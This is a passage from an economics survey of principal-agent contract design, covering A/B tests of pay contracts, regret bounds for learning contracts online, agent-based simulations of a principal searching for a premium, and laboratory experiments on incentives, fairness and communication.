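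Larger changes require two more assumptions. The probability of each output must change linearly with effort. Effort must also respond to the reward for extra effort with a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent increase in that reward always raises effort by the same percentage.

Georgiadis and Powell checked their method on the six treatments in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment that had performance pay. They used the results of two treatments to predict average output in the other four. When both were piece rates or both were bonuses, the predictions were off by 1.6 percent on average. Predictions based on two piece rates were off by 0.7 percent on average for output under other piece rates, but underestimated output under the bonuses by a few percent.

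With a mix of piece rates and bonuses, the average error was still only about 2 percent, but the largest was nearly 11 percent. Workers could see their score as they went, and many finished just above the 2,000 points needed for the bonus. A piece rate and a bonus can therefore produce similar average scores but very different distributions, and the method then attributes the whole difference in distribution to a tiny difference in effort.

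They also used each test to design a new contract. On average, these contracts achieved 68 percent of the possible increase in profit. The figure stayed between 65 and 69 percent when they varied the risk aversion that the employer assumed. In data from another experiment, in which people entered data, the contracts achieved about 75 percent.

The recommended contracts were not linear. Georgiadis and Powell's *A/B Contracts Online Appendix* shows examples that pay the minimum up to a cutoff and more above it.

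These results are encouraging, but nobody worked under the new contracts. Georgiadis and Powell calculated the profits with a more detailed model fitted to the same experiment. The sums were also small, and Georgiadis and Powell assume that workers think about their earnings from the task separately from their other money. If workers didn't, they would be almost risk-neutral over a few dollars, and we would learn little from the experiment about a salesperson whose monthly income is at stake.

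The theory also assumes unlimited data, but a small firm has few workers to compare. Workers who know about the test may also behave differently. They may hold back if they expect the results to determine their future pay, and those on the worse contract may resent it. Georgiadis and Powell suggest assigning whole teams to the same contract and basing decisions on the output of large groups, so that no one person gains much by holding back.

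### Trying contracts on one agent after another

A platform that hires thousands of workers can keep experimenting with contracts. In the standard model of online learning, a new agent arrives in each of T rounds. The principal offers a contract, the agent chooses the action that is best for him, and she sees only the result. Computer scientists judge her method by its regret, which is the total profit she would have made by using the best single contract in every round, minus what she made.

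For linear contracts, the principal can try every premium on a grid and increasingly use the ones that have done best. Suppose that output is worth between 0 and 1, and that neighbouring premiums are ε apart. Over T rounds, she loses at most εT because the best premium may lie between grid points. She loses about √(T/ε) more by testing the 1/ε premiums, because each needs enough rounds to separate its effect from luck. The two losses are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), which gives a total loss, or regret, of about T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the average loss per round is around 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

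A grid works even though a small change in the premium can make the agent switch to a completely different action. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, explain that there is always a "safe" direction, so it is better to try a premium slightly above the best one than slightly below it. In the earlier example of a risk-neutral agent who can either do work worth 100 at a cost of 25 or do nothing, the best premium is 0.25, which leaves the principal with 75. At 0.26 she keeps 74, but at 0.24 the agent does nothing and she gets nothing.

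No method can beat T^(2/3) in general, but the worst cases involve agents with many possible actions. In *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards*, Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) reduced the regret to about √(nT) for an agent with a small number n of actions. Their method looks for premiums where the agent's behaviour changes a lot, discards premiums that are clearly too low or too high, and then searches the rest for smaller changes. With four actions and a million rounds, the regret is around 2,000 instead of 10,000. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from luck in the results, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues note that regret hardly grows if the principal can observe the average profit from each contract instead of a single result.

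Learning takes much longer if she can set a separate payment for each possible result. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, proved that with m possible results, the lowest regret she can guarantee grows like T^(m/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per round then shrinks as follows:

| Possible results | After 1,000 rounds | After a million rounds |
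|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly the loss shrinks, not how large it is. An employer who grades work on a ten-point scale instead of pass or fail can write a better contract if she knows the agent, but if she doesn't, she may need far more time to find it. This is another argument for linear pay, where she has only one number to learn. Dütting and colleagues consider it an open question whether the monotone likelihood ratio condition would make learning faster.

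Knowing more about the work can also speed up learning. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study workers who either make an effort or don't. The principal knows how likely each result is in both cases, but not a worker's cost of effort, meaning how much he minds it. A contract then affects a worker's choice only through how much more he can expect to earn by making an effort. The regret is about T^(2/3) if workers differ and √T if they are all the same, however many results are possible. When workers are all the same, the principal narrows down their cost by raising and lowering the reward, then offers a contract that pays slightly more than she thinks necessary. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) covers more than two levels of effort, with regret of about T^(3/4) if workers' costs are not too concentrated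 around any one value.

These guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that each agent is risk-neutral, knows exactly what is best for him and thinks only about the current round. Ai and colleagues cite work that relaxes some of these assumptions, including a method for agents with limited risk aversion and another for agents who choose only approximately optimal actions.

A salesperson who stays for years can influence what the owner learns. If he works hard for a low premium, she learns that she doesn't need to pay him more, so he may do better by working less until she raises the premium. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) models an agent who manipulates a principal in this way without her realising it.

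## Searching for the premium with limited information

The online learning methods above are for a principal who knows little about her agents but can try contracts thousands of times. Leitner and Wall, two management researchers at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, studied nearly the opposite case. Their principal knows the agent's preferences exactly but knows nothing about luck, and she has 20 periods in which to find a good premium. They used an agent-based simulation, a computer program in which each party follows fixed rules. ("Agent" in this phrase means any simulated decision-maker, so the principal is one too.)

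### The simulated contract

Treat each period as a month. If the agent's effort is a and luck is θ, output is

x = ρa + θ,

where ρ is his productivity. The principal pays him φx, where φ is the premium, and keeps the rest. As in the sharecropper's contract, there is no salary. The agent's utility is

(1 − exp(−ηφx))/η − 0.1a²,

where η is his risk aversion. Leitner and Wall set η = 0.5 and ρ = 50, although they define productivity as a number between 0 and 1. Luck is normally distributed with a mean of zero.

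Neither party knows the distribution of luck. The agent sees each month's luck once the month is over and forecasts the next month's by averaging the values he remembers. The principal sees only output, so she has to estimate luck. She subtracts what the agent would have produced at the effort she intended, ã:

estimated luck = x − ρã = θ + ρ(a − ã).

If the agent chooses a different effort from the one the principal intends, she mistakes the difference in output for luck. Suppose she intends an effort of 1.8, which would produce 90, but he works at 1.7, which produces 85. Luck adds 10, so output is 95. She attributes only 5 of that to luck and never learns that he worked less than she intended.

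The agent departs from the principal's plan only when his forecast of luck differs from hers. In this paper, both remember equally far back. If they start with the same forecast, he does what she intended, her estimate is correct, and their forecasts stay the same. The misreading therefore matters mainly in the companion papers, where one side remembers more than the other.

Both parties also treat their forecast as certain. An agent who expects luck to be zero chooses the same effort whether luck typically moves output by 5 or by 60, so the cost of risk, which determines the premium in the linear-exponential-normal model, does not affect his choice. Noise affects behaviour in the simulation only by making forecasts wrong.

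### The best premium without noise

Suppose luck is always zero and both parties know it. One more unit of effort brings the agent 50φ more money, and each unit of money adds exp(−φx/2) to his satisfaction. He works until this gain equals the burden of the extra effort:

50φ × exp(−25φa) = 0.2a.

Solving this for several premiums gives:

| Premium | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
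| Effort | 1.09 | 1.65 | 1.92 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Agent's pay | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| Principal's profit | 54.3 | 81.8 | 93.9 | 77.4 | 54.5 | 11.3 |

The agent's effort peaks at √(10/e), or about 1.92, when the premium is 2.1 percent. Above that, a larger premium makes the agent work less. The principal's profit is highest at almost the same point, with a premium of 2.0 percent.

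This happens because his utility is separable, meaning it equals his satisfaction from pay minus his dissatisfaction from effort, and neither depends on the other. A higher premium raises the money he gets for each unit of effort, but it also makes him richer, and money means less to him the more he has. Once his pay exceeds 2, the second effect is stronger. His satisfaction from pay can never exceed 2 units, and at a premium of 10 percent it is already 1.9. In the linear-exponential-normal model, where the cost of effort is measured in money, effort always rises with the premium.

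The simulation's optimum is also only the best result achievable with a contract that pays the agent a pure share of output. Without noise, the principal could instead pay 8.1 for an output of 222 and nothing for any lower output. If the agent's outside option is worth nothing, he would accept and work at 4.43, more than twice the simulation's "optimal" effort, and the principal would keep about 214 instead of 94. An agent who works at 95 percent of the simulation's optimum may therefore still be far from the result that a better type of contract would produce.

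### How the principal searches

The principal could find the best premium by solving the equation above. In the simulation, she instead looks for a better effort level each month and then sets the premium that should bring it about. (Two premiums often lead to the same effort, such as 1 percent and 4.8 percent for an effort of 1.65, and she prefers the cheaper one.)

The principal starts with a random effort level as her target. At the end of each month, she uses her forecast of luck to work out which effort levels are feasible. The lowest is the least effort at which the agent would still accept the contract, and the highest is the most he could be induced to choose. She doesn't see every effort level in this range. She draws two alternatives at random, either from a band around her current target or from the rest of the range. Of these two and the current target, the one she expects to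 yield the highest profit becomes next month's target.

The local band covers a tenth, a fifth or a third of the range. Another setting controls how often she searches outside it. Leitner and Wall wanted her to search widely after bad luck, but their printed rule triggers a wide search after good luck, and does so less often when her supposed tendency to search widely is higher. This matters little because the setting hardly changes the results.

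### How close effort comes to the optimum

Leitner and Wall varied four things: memory (one month, three months or unlimited), the width of the local band, the tendency to search widely, and turbulence, which is the standard deviation of luck as a percentage of optimal output. They ran each of the resulting 108 scenarios 700 times, for 20 months each time, and reported average effort in the last month as a share of the optimum. This share ranged from 65 to 97 percent across the scenarios.

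With a medium local band and an equal tendency towards local and wide searches, average effort was:

| Turbulence | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one month | 82% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Memory of three months | 91% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Unlimited memory | 96% | 93% | 92% | 90% |

Memory made the largest difference. Extending it from one month to the whole history raised effort by 14 percentage points in the calmest environment and by 19 to 24 points in the others. Turbulence usually lowered effort, but when the parties remembered only one month, effort was no lower at 65 percent turbulence than at 45 percent.

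The width of the local band mattered mainly when memory was short and the environment was calm. Under those conditions, widening the band from a tenth to a third of the range raised final effort from 74 to 83 percent. It also sped up the search, as the principal came within about 20 percent of the optimum after 8 months with the widest band and after about 16 with the medium one. In more turbulent environments, average effort levelled off after about five months, well short of the optimum.

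### The Sisyphus effect

When the principal's target gets close to the highest feasible effort, a small change in her forecast can make that target infeasible. She doesn't know where the limit is and can't tell how far the target exceeds it, so she moves to a random point in the new range and starts again. Leitner and Wall call this the Sisyphus effect, after the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill again and again.

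The equations show what sets the boulder rolling. If both parties forecast luck of θ̂, effort is highest when the agent expects to earn 2, which gives

a(50a + θ̂) = 500/e.

Higher expected luck lowers the maximum feasible effort, because the agent expects more pay for the same work and so values extra money less. If forecast luck rises from 0 to 10, the limit falls from 1.92 to 1.82. A principal who was aiming for 1.85 then has to restart her search, because that effort is no longer feasible.

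Leitner and Wall do not report how often this happens, but the formula gives a rough estimate for a target 5 percent below the limit. With a memory of one month, her forecast is last month's luck, so the chance that the limit drops below her target the next month is about 7 percent at the lowest turbulence and 45 percent at the highest. With unlimited memory, one more month hardly changes the average, so by the end of the simulation the chance is around 0.2 percent, even at the highest turbulence.

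A restart sets the principal back considerably because the new target is random. If the lowest feasible effort is near zero, a random target averages only about half of the highest feasible effort. The principal must therefore trade off a high target against one that will survive a change in her forecast. Leitner and Wall call the distance between her target and the limit the "stability margin". They argue that a wide local band helps because most wide searches find nothing better once her target is close to the limit, so she stops further from it. They suggest that a principal who settles for a good enough effort might keep it for longer than one who always looks for the best.

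### Excess effort

The agent sometimes works harder than the optimum, which Leitner and Wall call excess effort. In the same scenarios as before, the share of months in which this happened, and the average amount by which he then exceeded the optimum, were:

| Turbulence | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one month | 3% of months, by 1% | 5%, by 8% | 12%, by 21% | 21%, by 30% |
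| Memory of three months | 5%, by 1% | 11%, by 5% | 16%, by 9% | 22%, by 14% |
| Unlimited memory | 5%, by 1% | 13%, by 3% | 18%, by 5% | 19%, by 7% |

Over all 108 scenarios, excess effort occurred in 1 to 23 percent of months, and its average size was between 0.5 and 32 percent.

The same formula explains this. After a terrible month, an agent with a short memory expects another. He thinks he will be poor, so extra money matters more to him and he can be induced to work harder. If bad luck took away 62 last month, one standard deviation at the highest turbulence, the limit on his effort rises from 1.92 to 2.64. With a memory of one month, the formula implies that when effort at the limit exceeds the optimum, it does so by an average of 31 percent at the highest turbulence and 20 percent at the next level. The simulation produced very similar results.

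Excess effort is larger when memory is short because forecasts are worse. In calm and moderately turbulent environments, short memory also makes it rarer, because the principal restarts more often and so seldom aims near the limit. Leitner and Wall conclude that she can use the contracts she offers to influence how often the agent works too hard, but that the amount of excess effort depends on his information.

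Excess effort also raises the average, which therefore understates how far effort falls short the rest of the time. At the highest turbulence with a memory of one month, the agent exceeds the optimum by 30 percent about a fifth of the time. Without that excess, average effort would be around 65 percent of the optimum instead of 71 percent. This helps explain why average effort does not keep falling as turbulence rises.

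Leitner and Wall suggest that an employer could mistake excess effort for gratitude. Both sides are selfish in their model, so hard work alone doesn't prove that a worker is repaying generous treatment. They don't offer evidence that actual workers who seem grateful are making forecasting errors. The mechanism also requires quite a strong error, in which a worker pushes himself because last month's bad luck makes him expect to be poor. In the linear-exponential-normal model, a wrong forecast of average luck would not change his effort.

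### Who loses when memory is short

Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2020), in *An Agent-Based Model of Delegation Relationships With Hidden-Action*, let one side remember everything and the other only one or five months. Average effort in the last month, as a share of the optimum, was:

| | Turbulence 5% | Turbulence 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Principal remembers one month | 91% | 81% |
| Principal remembers five months | 95% | 88% |
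| Agent remembers one month | 98% | 95% |
| Agent remembers five months | 98% | 95% |

The agent's memory made no difference to average effort, although a longer memory made his effort less variable. In the turbulent environment, average effort stopped changing significantly after 4 to 9 months instead of 7 to 14, which surprised Reinwald and colleagues. But this is an average over 700 runs, and it settles at a lower level. Individual principals can keep climbing and restarting after the average has settled.

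This version uses different numbers, which change the problem a lot. Output is a + θ, and effort lowers the agent's utility by a²/2. Without noise, the best premium is about 45 percent, close to the one-half share for a risk-neutral agent with quadratic disutility of effort, and the best effort is 0.41. The agent earns so little that his utility is almost linear over the relevant range. If he misjudges luck by one standard deviation in the turbulent environment, his effort changes by about 4 percent, compared with more than 20 percent in the later paper, so his memory hardly matters.

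In *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations*, Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021) measured utility instead of effort. The agent was worse off when luck varied more and when the principal remembered only three months instead of everything. His own memory again had no effect. The principal's utility did not differ significantly between any of the scenarios. They conclude that the agent bears the whole loss and that the principal has no reason to improve her memory. The 2020 paper had recommended that she gather information to raise her utility, but it had measured only effort.

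The three of them also wrote *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021). In Leitner and Wall's summary of this line of work, the agent gains little even if he invests in gathering information, because his utility depends too heavily on the principal's choices.

The arithmetic of a pure share helps explain why the loss falls on the agent. Suppose the principal aims for 20 percent less effort than would be best for her, and there is no noise:

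| | 2020 version | Leitner and Wall's later version |
|---|---|---|
| Best premium | 45% | 2.0% |
| Premium at the lower effort | 35% | 0.9% |
| Principal's loss of profit | 5% | 19% |
| Agent's loss of utility | 38% | 63% |

In the 2020 version, a lower premium reduces output, but the principal saves most of the lost value in premium payments. Her profit changes little near its maximum, as it did for the owner who chose a slightly wrong premium and adjusted the salary. The agent produces less and receives less for each unit, with no salary to make up the difference. The principal would have trouble detecting a 5 percent loss of her own when luck moves output by 45 percent.

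In the later version, pay is so small that the principal bears nearly all of the lost output, which would give her a good reason to remember more. The finding that the agent bears the whole loss therefore depends on the numbers used and on the absence of a salary. With a salary, the agent could insist on his outside option, and the principal would bear the loss.

### Is the problem information or the search?

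Leitner and Wall conclude that the optimal incentive scheme does not emerge when information is limited. But their principal has to both forecast luck and search for a target at random. They did not simulate a principal who makes the same forecasts and then calculates the best premium.

The equations above are enough to work out how she would do. Let h be forecast luck as a fraction of optimal output. If she chooses the premium that makes effort highest, which is almost the same as the most profitable one, the agent's effort as a share of the optimum is

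√(1 + h²/4) − h/2.

Forecasts that are too high and too low are equally likely, so the second term averages out to zero. The first is never less than 1. On average, then, the agent works slightly more than the optimum, however bad the forecasts are. The table compares this calculation with the simulated search:

| Turbulence | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one month, simulated search | 82% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
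| Memory of one month, direct calculation | 100% | 101% | 102% | 105% |
| Unlimited memory, simulated search | 96% | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Unlimited memory, direct calculation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The calculation leaves out the rare months in which an agent with a poor outside option would expect so little luck that he refused the contract.)

Bad information still hurts the agent in this calculation. With a memory of one month at the highest turbulence, effort is typically about a third above or below the optimum. But the errors largely cancel, and the principal would earn about 98 a month on average, compared with at most 68 under the simulated search. The shortfall in average effort therefore comes from how the search reacts to bad forecasts. When the forecast changes, the principal drops a good target and picks a new one at random, which nearly always lowers effort.

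Effort remains below the optimum even when the search has nearly perfect information. With unlimited memory and turbulence of 5 percent, the forecast is off by only about 1 percent of output by the last month, but effort is still 3 to 5 percent too low in most scenarios.

Some kind of search is realistic, since real employers don't know everything a worker could do, but the simulated principal has an odd mixture of knowledge and ignorance. To find the premium for a target, she has to know the agent's utility function, his productivity and how he responds to pay. Anyone who can calculate the premium that leads to an effort of 1.8 can do the same for 1.9, and can see which targets no premium will achieve. A principal who didn't know the agent's options couldn't calculate the premium for her target and would have to learn from results alone. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023) studies how many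 rounds this takes when she cannot tell which action the agent took.

The simulations are good evidence that abandoning a contract entirely when it stops looking feasible, a plausible habit, can do a lot of harm in a noisy environment. They are much weaker evidence that limited information by itself keeps effort below the optimum.

### Other ways of learning

Earlier work had already simulated principals and agents who adapt, going back at least to Rose and Willemain's *The principal-agent problem with adaptive players* (1996). *Experimentation and Learning in Repeated Cooperation* compares several learning strategies for a principal who does not fully know the agent's preferences, and tests them on different types of agent.

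*Learning by doing vs. learning from others in a principal-agent model* (Arifovic and Karaivanov, 2010) simulates principals who try to learn the best output-sharing contract without knowing the agents' preferences or technology. Some learn only from their own experience, while others also copy contracts that have worked well for other principals. The principals who copied others did much better.

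Arifovic and Karaivanov give three reasons why it is difficult for a principal to learn the best contract on her own. First, luck can make a good contract look worse than a bad one. Second, the best contract gives the agent only just enough to accept, so a slightly less generous one leaves the principal with nothing. Third, some learning rules require her to guess what she would have earned from contracts she didn't offer, and she guesses wrongly because she ignores how the agent would have responded. For example, a principal who has been paying 10 percent might calculate that she would have earned more from the same output at 5 percent, when the agent would have left.

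A principal who can see that a dozen others pay around 10 percent is much less likely to make this mistake. Leitner and Wall's principal has no one to copy. When her target becomes infeasible, she cannot return to a lower target that worked before, because she remembers past luck but not past contracts.

Learning from earlier contracts can also introduce loopholes. Badawi describes a principal-agent simulation in which new contracts combine terms from older ones that performed well, much as lawyers adapt old documents. The parties gradually learn to allow the agent more activity, and loopholes appear as a by-product. The motivating case is a debt contract with a loophole that allowed the clothing company J. Crew to move 250 million dollars of collateral out of its lenders' reach in 2016. A contract that pays the agent a simple share of output leaves less room for such loopholes because it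 has only one term.

Leitner and Wall's agent never thinks beyond the current month, which protects their principal from manipulation. Suppose the principal remembers only one month, expects luck of zero and offers a premium of 1 percent to induce an effort of 1.65. If the agent works at 1.85 instead and luck is zero, output is 10 higher than she expected, which she attributes to good luck. She expects more good luck, concludes that he will need a stronger incentive to keep working at 1.65, and raises the premium to 1.1 percent. The extra effort lowers his satisfaction by about 0.006 units, after counting the extra pay, and the higher premium raises it by about 0.055 the next month. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies the harder problem of a principal who sees neither the agent's action nor his reward and must learn while the agent looks ahead.

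## Testing the contract on people in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the cost of effort, the odds of each result and what each side gets without a contract, and explains them to the participants. An employer would have to estimate these numbers. The experimenter also has to assume an attitude to risk, usually that people don't mind it, and can then calculate the optimal contract. Researchers can check whether principals offer incentive-compatible contracts, meaning ones that make high effort the best choice for the agent, and whether agents accept the offers and choose the effort that the theory predicts.

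### Contracts that spare the agent a loss

Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, had some participants write contracts for others. In this experiment and its 2007 sequel, the agent chose between two levels of effort, and the principal gained either 50 or 100. The cost of effort varied across four levels. At the lowest cost, theory predicts the contract (0, 25), which pays the agent nothing when the principal gains 50 and pays him 25 when she gains 100.

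The two constraints can lead to such a contract if, for example, high effort costs the agent 20 and produces the larger gain eight times in ten, while low effort costs him 13 and produces it half the time. If he is paid 25 for the larger gain and nothing otherwise, he earns 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average with high effort. This just covers his cost, so he is willing to accept. With low effort he earns 12.5 on average, which is less than the 13 it costs him, so he prefers high effort. The principal keeps the whole surplus, 70 on average.

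One time in five, though, the agent works hard and ends up 20 out of pocket. Keser and Willinger found that principals do not write contracts like this. They identified three principles in the offers:

- The agent earns at least as much for the better result as for the worse one.
- The agent must not risk a loss.
- The agent's net profit should not exceed the principal's.

Flannery and Roberts (2018) report in *The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game* that about half of the contracts in the 2000 experiment gave the agent a reason to choose high effort. None matched the theoretical optimum exactly, and the vast majority offered the agent significantly more.

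A principal can follow all three principles and still give the agent no incentive. In the example, a flat wage of 20 satisfies them, but the agent would choose low effort. She can follow the principles and provide an incentive only if the surplus is large enough. The agent needs at least 20 after a gain of 50 to avoid a loss, and at least 43.3 after a gain of 100 to make high effort worthwhile. After the cost of effort, this leaves him 18.7 on average and the principal 51.3. If both levels of effort cost 40 more, the surplus shrinks to 30. The agent still needs 18.7, so the principal gets at most 11.3, which breaks the third principle. She would have to give up one of her principles or settle for low effort, even though high effort would still be worth its cost.

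### One project under eight sets of rules

*Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) reports a much larger experiment, with 754 students in Cologne. A principal and an agent can carry out a project together or take 5 each. The project brings the principal 26 if it succeeds and 14 if it fails. High effort costs the agent 4, and the project then succeeds five times in six. Low effort costs nothing, but the project then always fails. The surplus is 20 on average with high effort, 14 with low effort and 10 without a contract.

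The two sides take turns making offers, and each extra round reduces both sides' earnings by 1 percent. This gives them about equal bargaining power, so theory predicts that they split the surplus evenly. An even split in this experiment is therefore not evidence that people care about fairness.

If the contract pays w1 after a success and w0 after a failure, the agent prefers high effort when

(5/6)w1 + (1/6)w0 − 4 ≥ w0.

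Rearranging gives (5/6)(w1 − w0) ≥ 4, so the wage for success must be at least 4.8 higher than the wage for failure. If pay cannot depend on the result, the gap is zero and a self-interested agent never works.

Hoppe and Schmitz varied whether the contract could specify effort, whether pay could depend on output, and whether the two sides could send each other written messages. When pay could not depend on output, only the principal learned how the project had turned out. Theory predicts low effort when effort is hidden and pay cannot depend on output, and high effort otherwise. The share of all pairs that ended with high effort was:

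| | Effort hidden | Effort hidden, with messages | Contract specifies effort | Contract specifies effort, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay can depend on output | 61% | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Pay cannot depend on output | 6% | 40% | 70% | 65% |

The theory correctly predicts the most common choice in all eight treatments. But even when the contract could specify effort and pay could depend on output, only 81 percent of the pairs without messages ended with high effort. Hidden effort therefore explains only about half of the gap between the 61 percent in the first cell and the predicted 100 percent.

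Most failures in that first cell came from the contract. Of the 18 pairs that ended without high effort, 3 signed no contract, 10 signed one with too small a gap, and only 5 had an agent who slacked although working would have paid him more. Agents worked in 27 of the 32 pairs where the gap was large enough, but in only 1 of the 11 where it was too small.

### What talking changes

Standard theory predicts that messages make no difference, because they don't change anyone's payoffs. In the experiment, they raised the rate of high effort from 61 to 81 percent when effort was hidden and pay could depend on output. The share of contracts with a large enough gap rose from 74 to 87 percent.

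Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the improvement to strategic uncertainty. Without messages, the principal may doubt that the agent has understood that working is in his own interest. The two most common contracts support this explanation:

| | 9 for failure, 15 for success | 7 for failure, 15 for success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works and the project succeeds | Principal 11, agent 11 | Principal 11, agent 11 |
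| Agent works and the project fails | Principal 5, agent 5 | Principal 7, agent 3 |
| Agent slacks | Principal 5, agent 9 | Principal 7, agent 7 |
| Agent's average gain from working | 1 | 2.7 |

When the contract could specify effort, most pairs that agreed on high effort chose the first contract, which always gives both sides the same. When effort was hidden and people couldn't send messages, the second contract was more popular. It gives the agent a stronger incentive to work and protects the principal better if the agent slacks anyway. When people could talk, the first contract again became the most common.

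Two students who did not know the purpose of the study classified the messages. When pay could depend on output, one side clarified something in 75 percent of the conversations that led to high effort and 6 percent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the difference between treatments, because pairs who understood the game well may have both written clearer messages and made better choices. Friendly conversations were also much more common among the pairs with high effort.

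Messages had an even larger effect when pay could not depend on output, raising both wages and the effort agents made at those higher wages. Theory predicts a wage of 7 and low effort in this case, which is roughly what happened without messages. Only 9 of 40 contracts paid 10 or more, and the agent worked under only 3 of those 9. With messages, 25 of 47 contracts paid 10 or more, and the agent worked under 19 of those 25. No agent worked for less than 10.

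An agent with a fixed wage of 14 gives up 4 by working, yet 8 of the 9 agents in this position worked. Both sides knew the odds, so bad forecasts of luck cannot explain this generosity, though they do explain the excess effort in Leitner and Wall's simulations. Promises are a more likely explanation. The coders found a promise in 66 percent of the conversations that led to high effort and in 2 percent of the others. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had already shown in 2006 that messages increase effort when the experimenter fixes the wage at 14. They attributed this to the guilt people feel when they let down someone who relies on them.

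Principals did better by trusting such a promise. A principal who paid 14 kept an average of 10 if the agent worked and nothing if he didn't. Since eight agents in nine worked, she could expect about 8.9, compared with 7 under the contract that theory predicts.

### A salary, a share and gratitude

Neither of these experiments lets the agent choose among more than two effort levels. In *Efficient Contracting and Fair Play in a Simple Principal-Agent Experiment* (Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein, 2002), principals could offer any feasible combination of a salary, which could be negative, and a share of the return. Linear contracts make it easy to separate the effect of incentives from that of reciprocity, the tendency to repay generous treatment. A self-interested agent's best effort depends only on his share, so if effort also rises with the salary, self-interest alone can't explain it.

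In the salesperson's example, a premium of 0.6 makes 60 the best effort level for him. Suppose the owner adds 20 to his salary and he thanks her by working at 70. After the extra commission, the additional effort leaves him only 0.5 worse off and earns her 4. Reciprocity can therefore raise effort considerably with little loss to the agent, but here the owner has paid 20 for a benefit of 4.

In their 1999 working paper, Anderhub and colleagues found that most agents behaved optimally given their contracts, but that agents rejected unfair contracts and that reciprocity partly drove their effort once they had accepted. Most offers aimed to divide the surplus fairly. Anderhub and colleagues call incentives of this kind "reciprocity-compatible", in contrast to other incentive devices in the literature.

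Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, reached a less favourable conclusion with a different kind of contract. Their agent chooses an effort e from 1 to 20, which costs him 7e − 7 and earns the principal 35e. The principal offers a wage and names the effort she wants. In some games she can also add a bonus of up to 80 for reaching that effort, or a fine of up to 80 for missing it. Incentives alone can secure an effort of at most 12, because that costs the agent 77, while an effort of 13 costs him 84, which is more than the largest bonus or fine. The surplus is 343 at an effort of 12 and 567 at an effort of 20, so voluntary effort could still raise it considerably.

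Gächter and colleagues found that agents under incentive-compatible contracts gave no more effort than the incentives induced, although they were willing to give more without incentives. Effort was also lower after the incentives were abolished, mainly because principals offered lower wages. Agents' response to a given wage changed much less.

The two results may differ because a share rewards every extra unit of effort, while a bonus or fine rewards nothing beyond the target. This is only a guess, because the contracts also differ in other ways. The principal in the 2025 experiments also sees how much effort the agent chose. If effort were hidden and output noisy, she could not be sure whether a good result came from gratitude or luck.

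Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let principals choose among a share of revenue, a bonus and a contract based on trust. A large majority chose the share, which was fair and the most efficient of the three. This suggests that people may choose linear pay because it divides the gains in a way that both sides find acceptable, a reason that the theories discussed earlier leave out.

### Human and computer agents

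A principal may offer a poor contract because she wants to be fair, because she doubts that the agent will respond sensibly, or because she can't work out a better one. Flannery and Roberts separated the last explanation from the other two by matching some principals with people and others with a computer. Principals knew that the computer always chose the effort level with the higher average payoff, and high effort if the payoffs were equal.

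The agent starts each round with 20 and can spend 12 of it on high effort. There are three possible results:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's revenue | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Probability with low effort | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Probability with high effort | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Best contract | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The high result is equally likely whatever the agent does, so it is no evidence of effort and a risk-neutral principal should pay nothing for it. High effort raises the chance of the medium result by three quarters, so a payment of 16 for that result just covers the cost of the effort. The principal keeps 27 on average, compared with 21 if she pays nothing and the agent slacks.

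Each principal wrote one contract per round, and the last five rounds counted for money:

| | Human agents | Computer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that pay more for medium than for high | 15.3% | 32.5% |
| Incentive-compatible contracts | 13.6% | 38.5% |
| Contracts better in theory than paying nothing | 4% | 22.5% |
| High effort | 40% | 38.5% |

Principals did better in theory when the agent was a computer, so beliefs about people and feelings towards them matter. But more than 60 percent of the contracts for computers still gave no incentive to work, which neither fairness nor doubt about the agent can explain. Many principals did not find a good contract, although some learned. In the last three rounds, 27.5 percent of the contracts for computers were better in theory than paying nothing.

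This is a hard test because the optimal contract pays less for the best result than for a worse one. But a principal could also have gotten the computer to work with a more ordinary contract of (0, 16, 16), which would have left her 23.

Human agents chose high effort far more often than their contracts gave them reason to. They did so under 12 of the 17 incentive-compatible contracts and 38 of the other 108. Flannery and Roberts classed 24 of those 108 as "fair", roughly meaning that they covered the cost of effort without giving away more than half the revenue. Agents chose high effort under 14 of the 24, but under only 2 of the 22 contracts that paid nothing.

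A principal who expects this can reasonably ignore the theoretical optimum. Suppose she offers (0, 12, 12), which compensates the agent for his effort but leaves him 3 better off on average if he slacks. She keeps 27 if he works, as much as under the best contract, and 18 if he slacks. She therefore does better than by paying nothing as long as he works more than a third of the time. Principals with human agents earned slightly more than those with computer agents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

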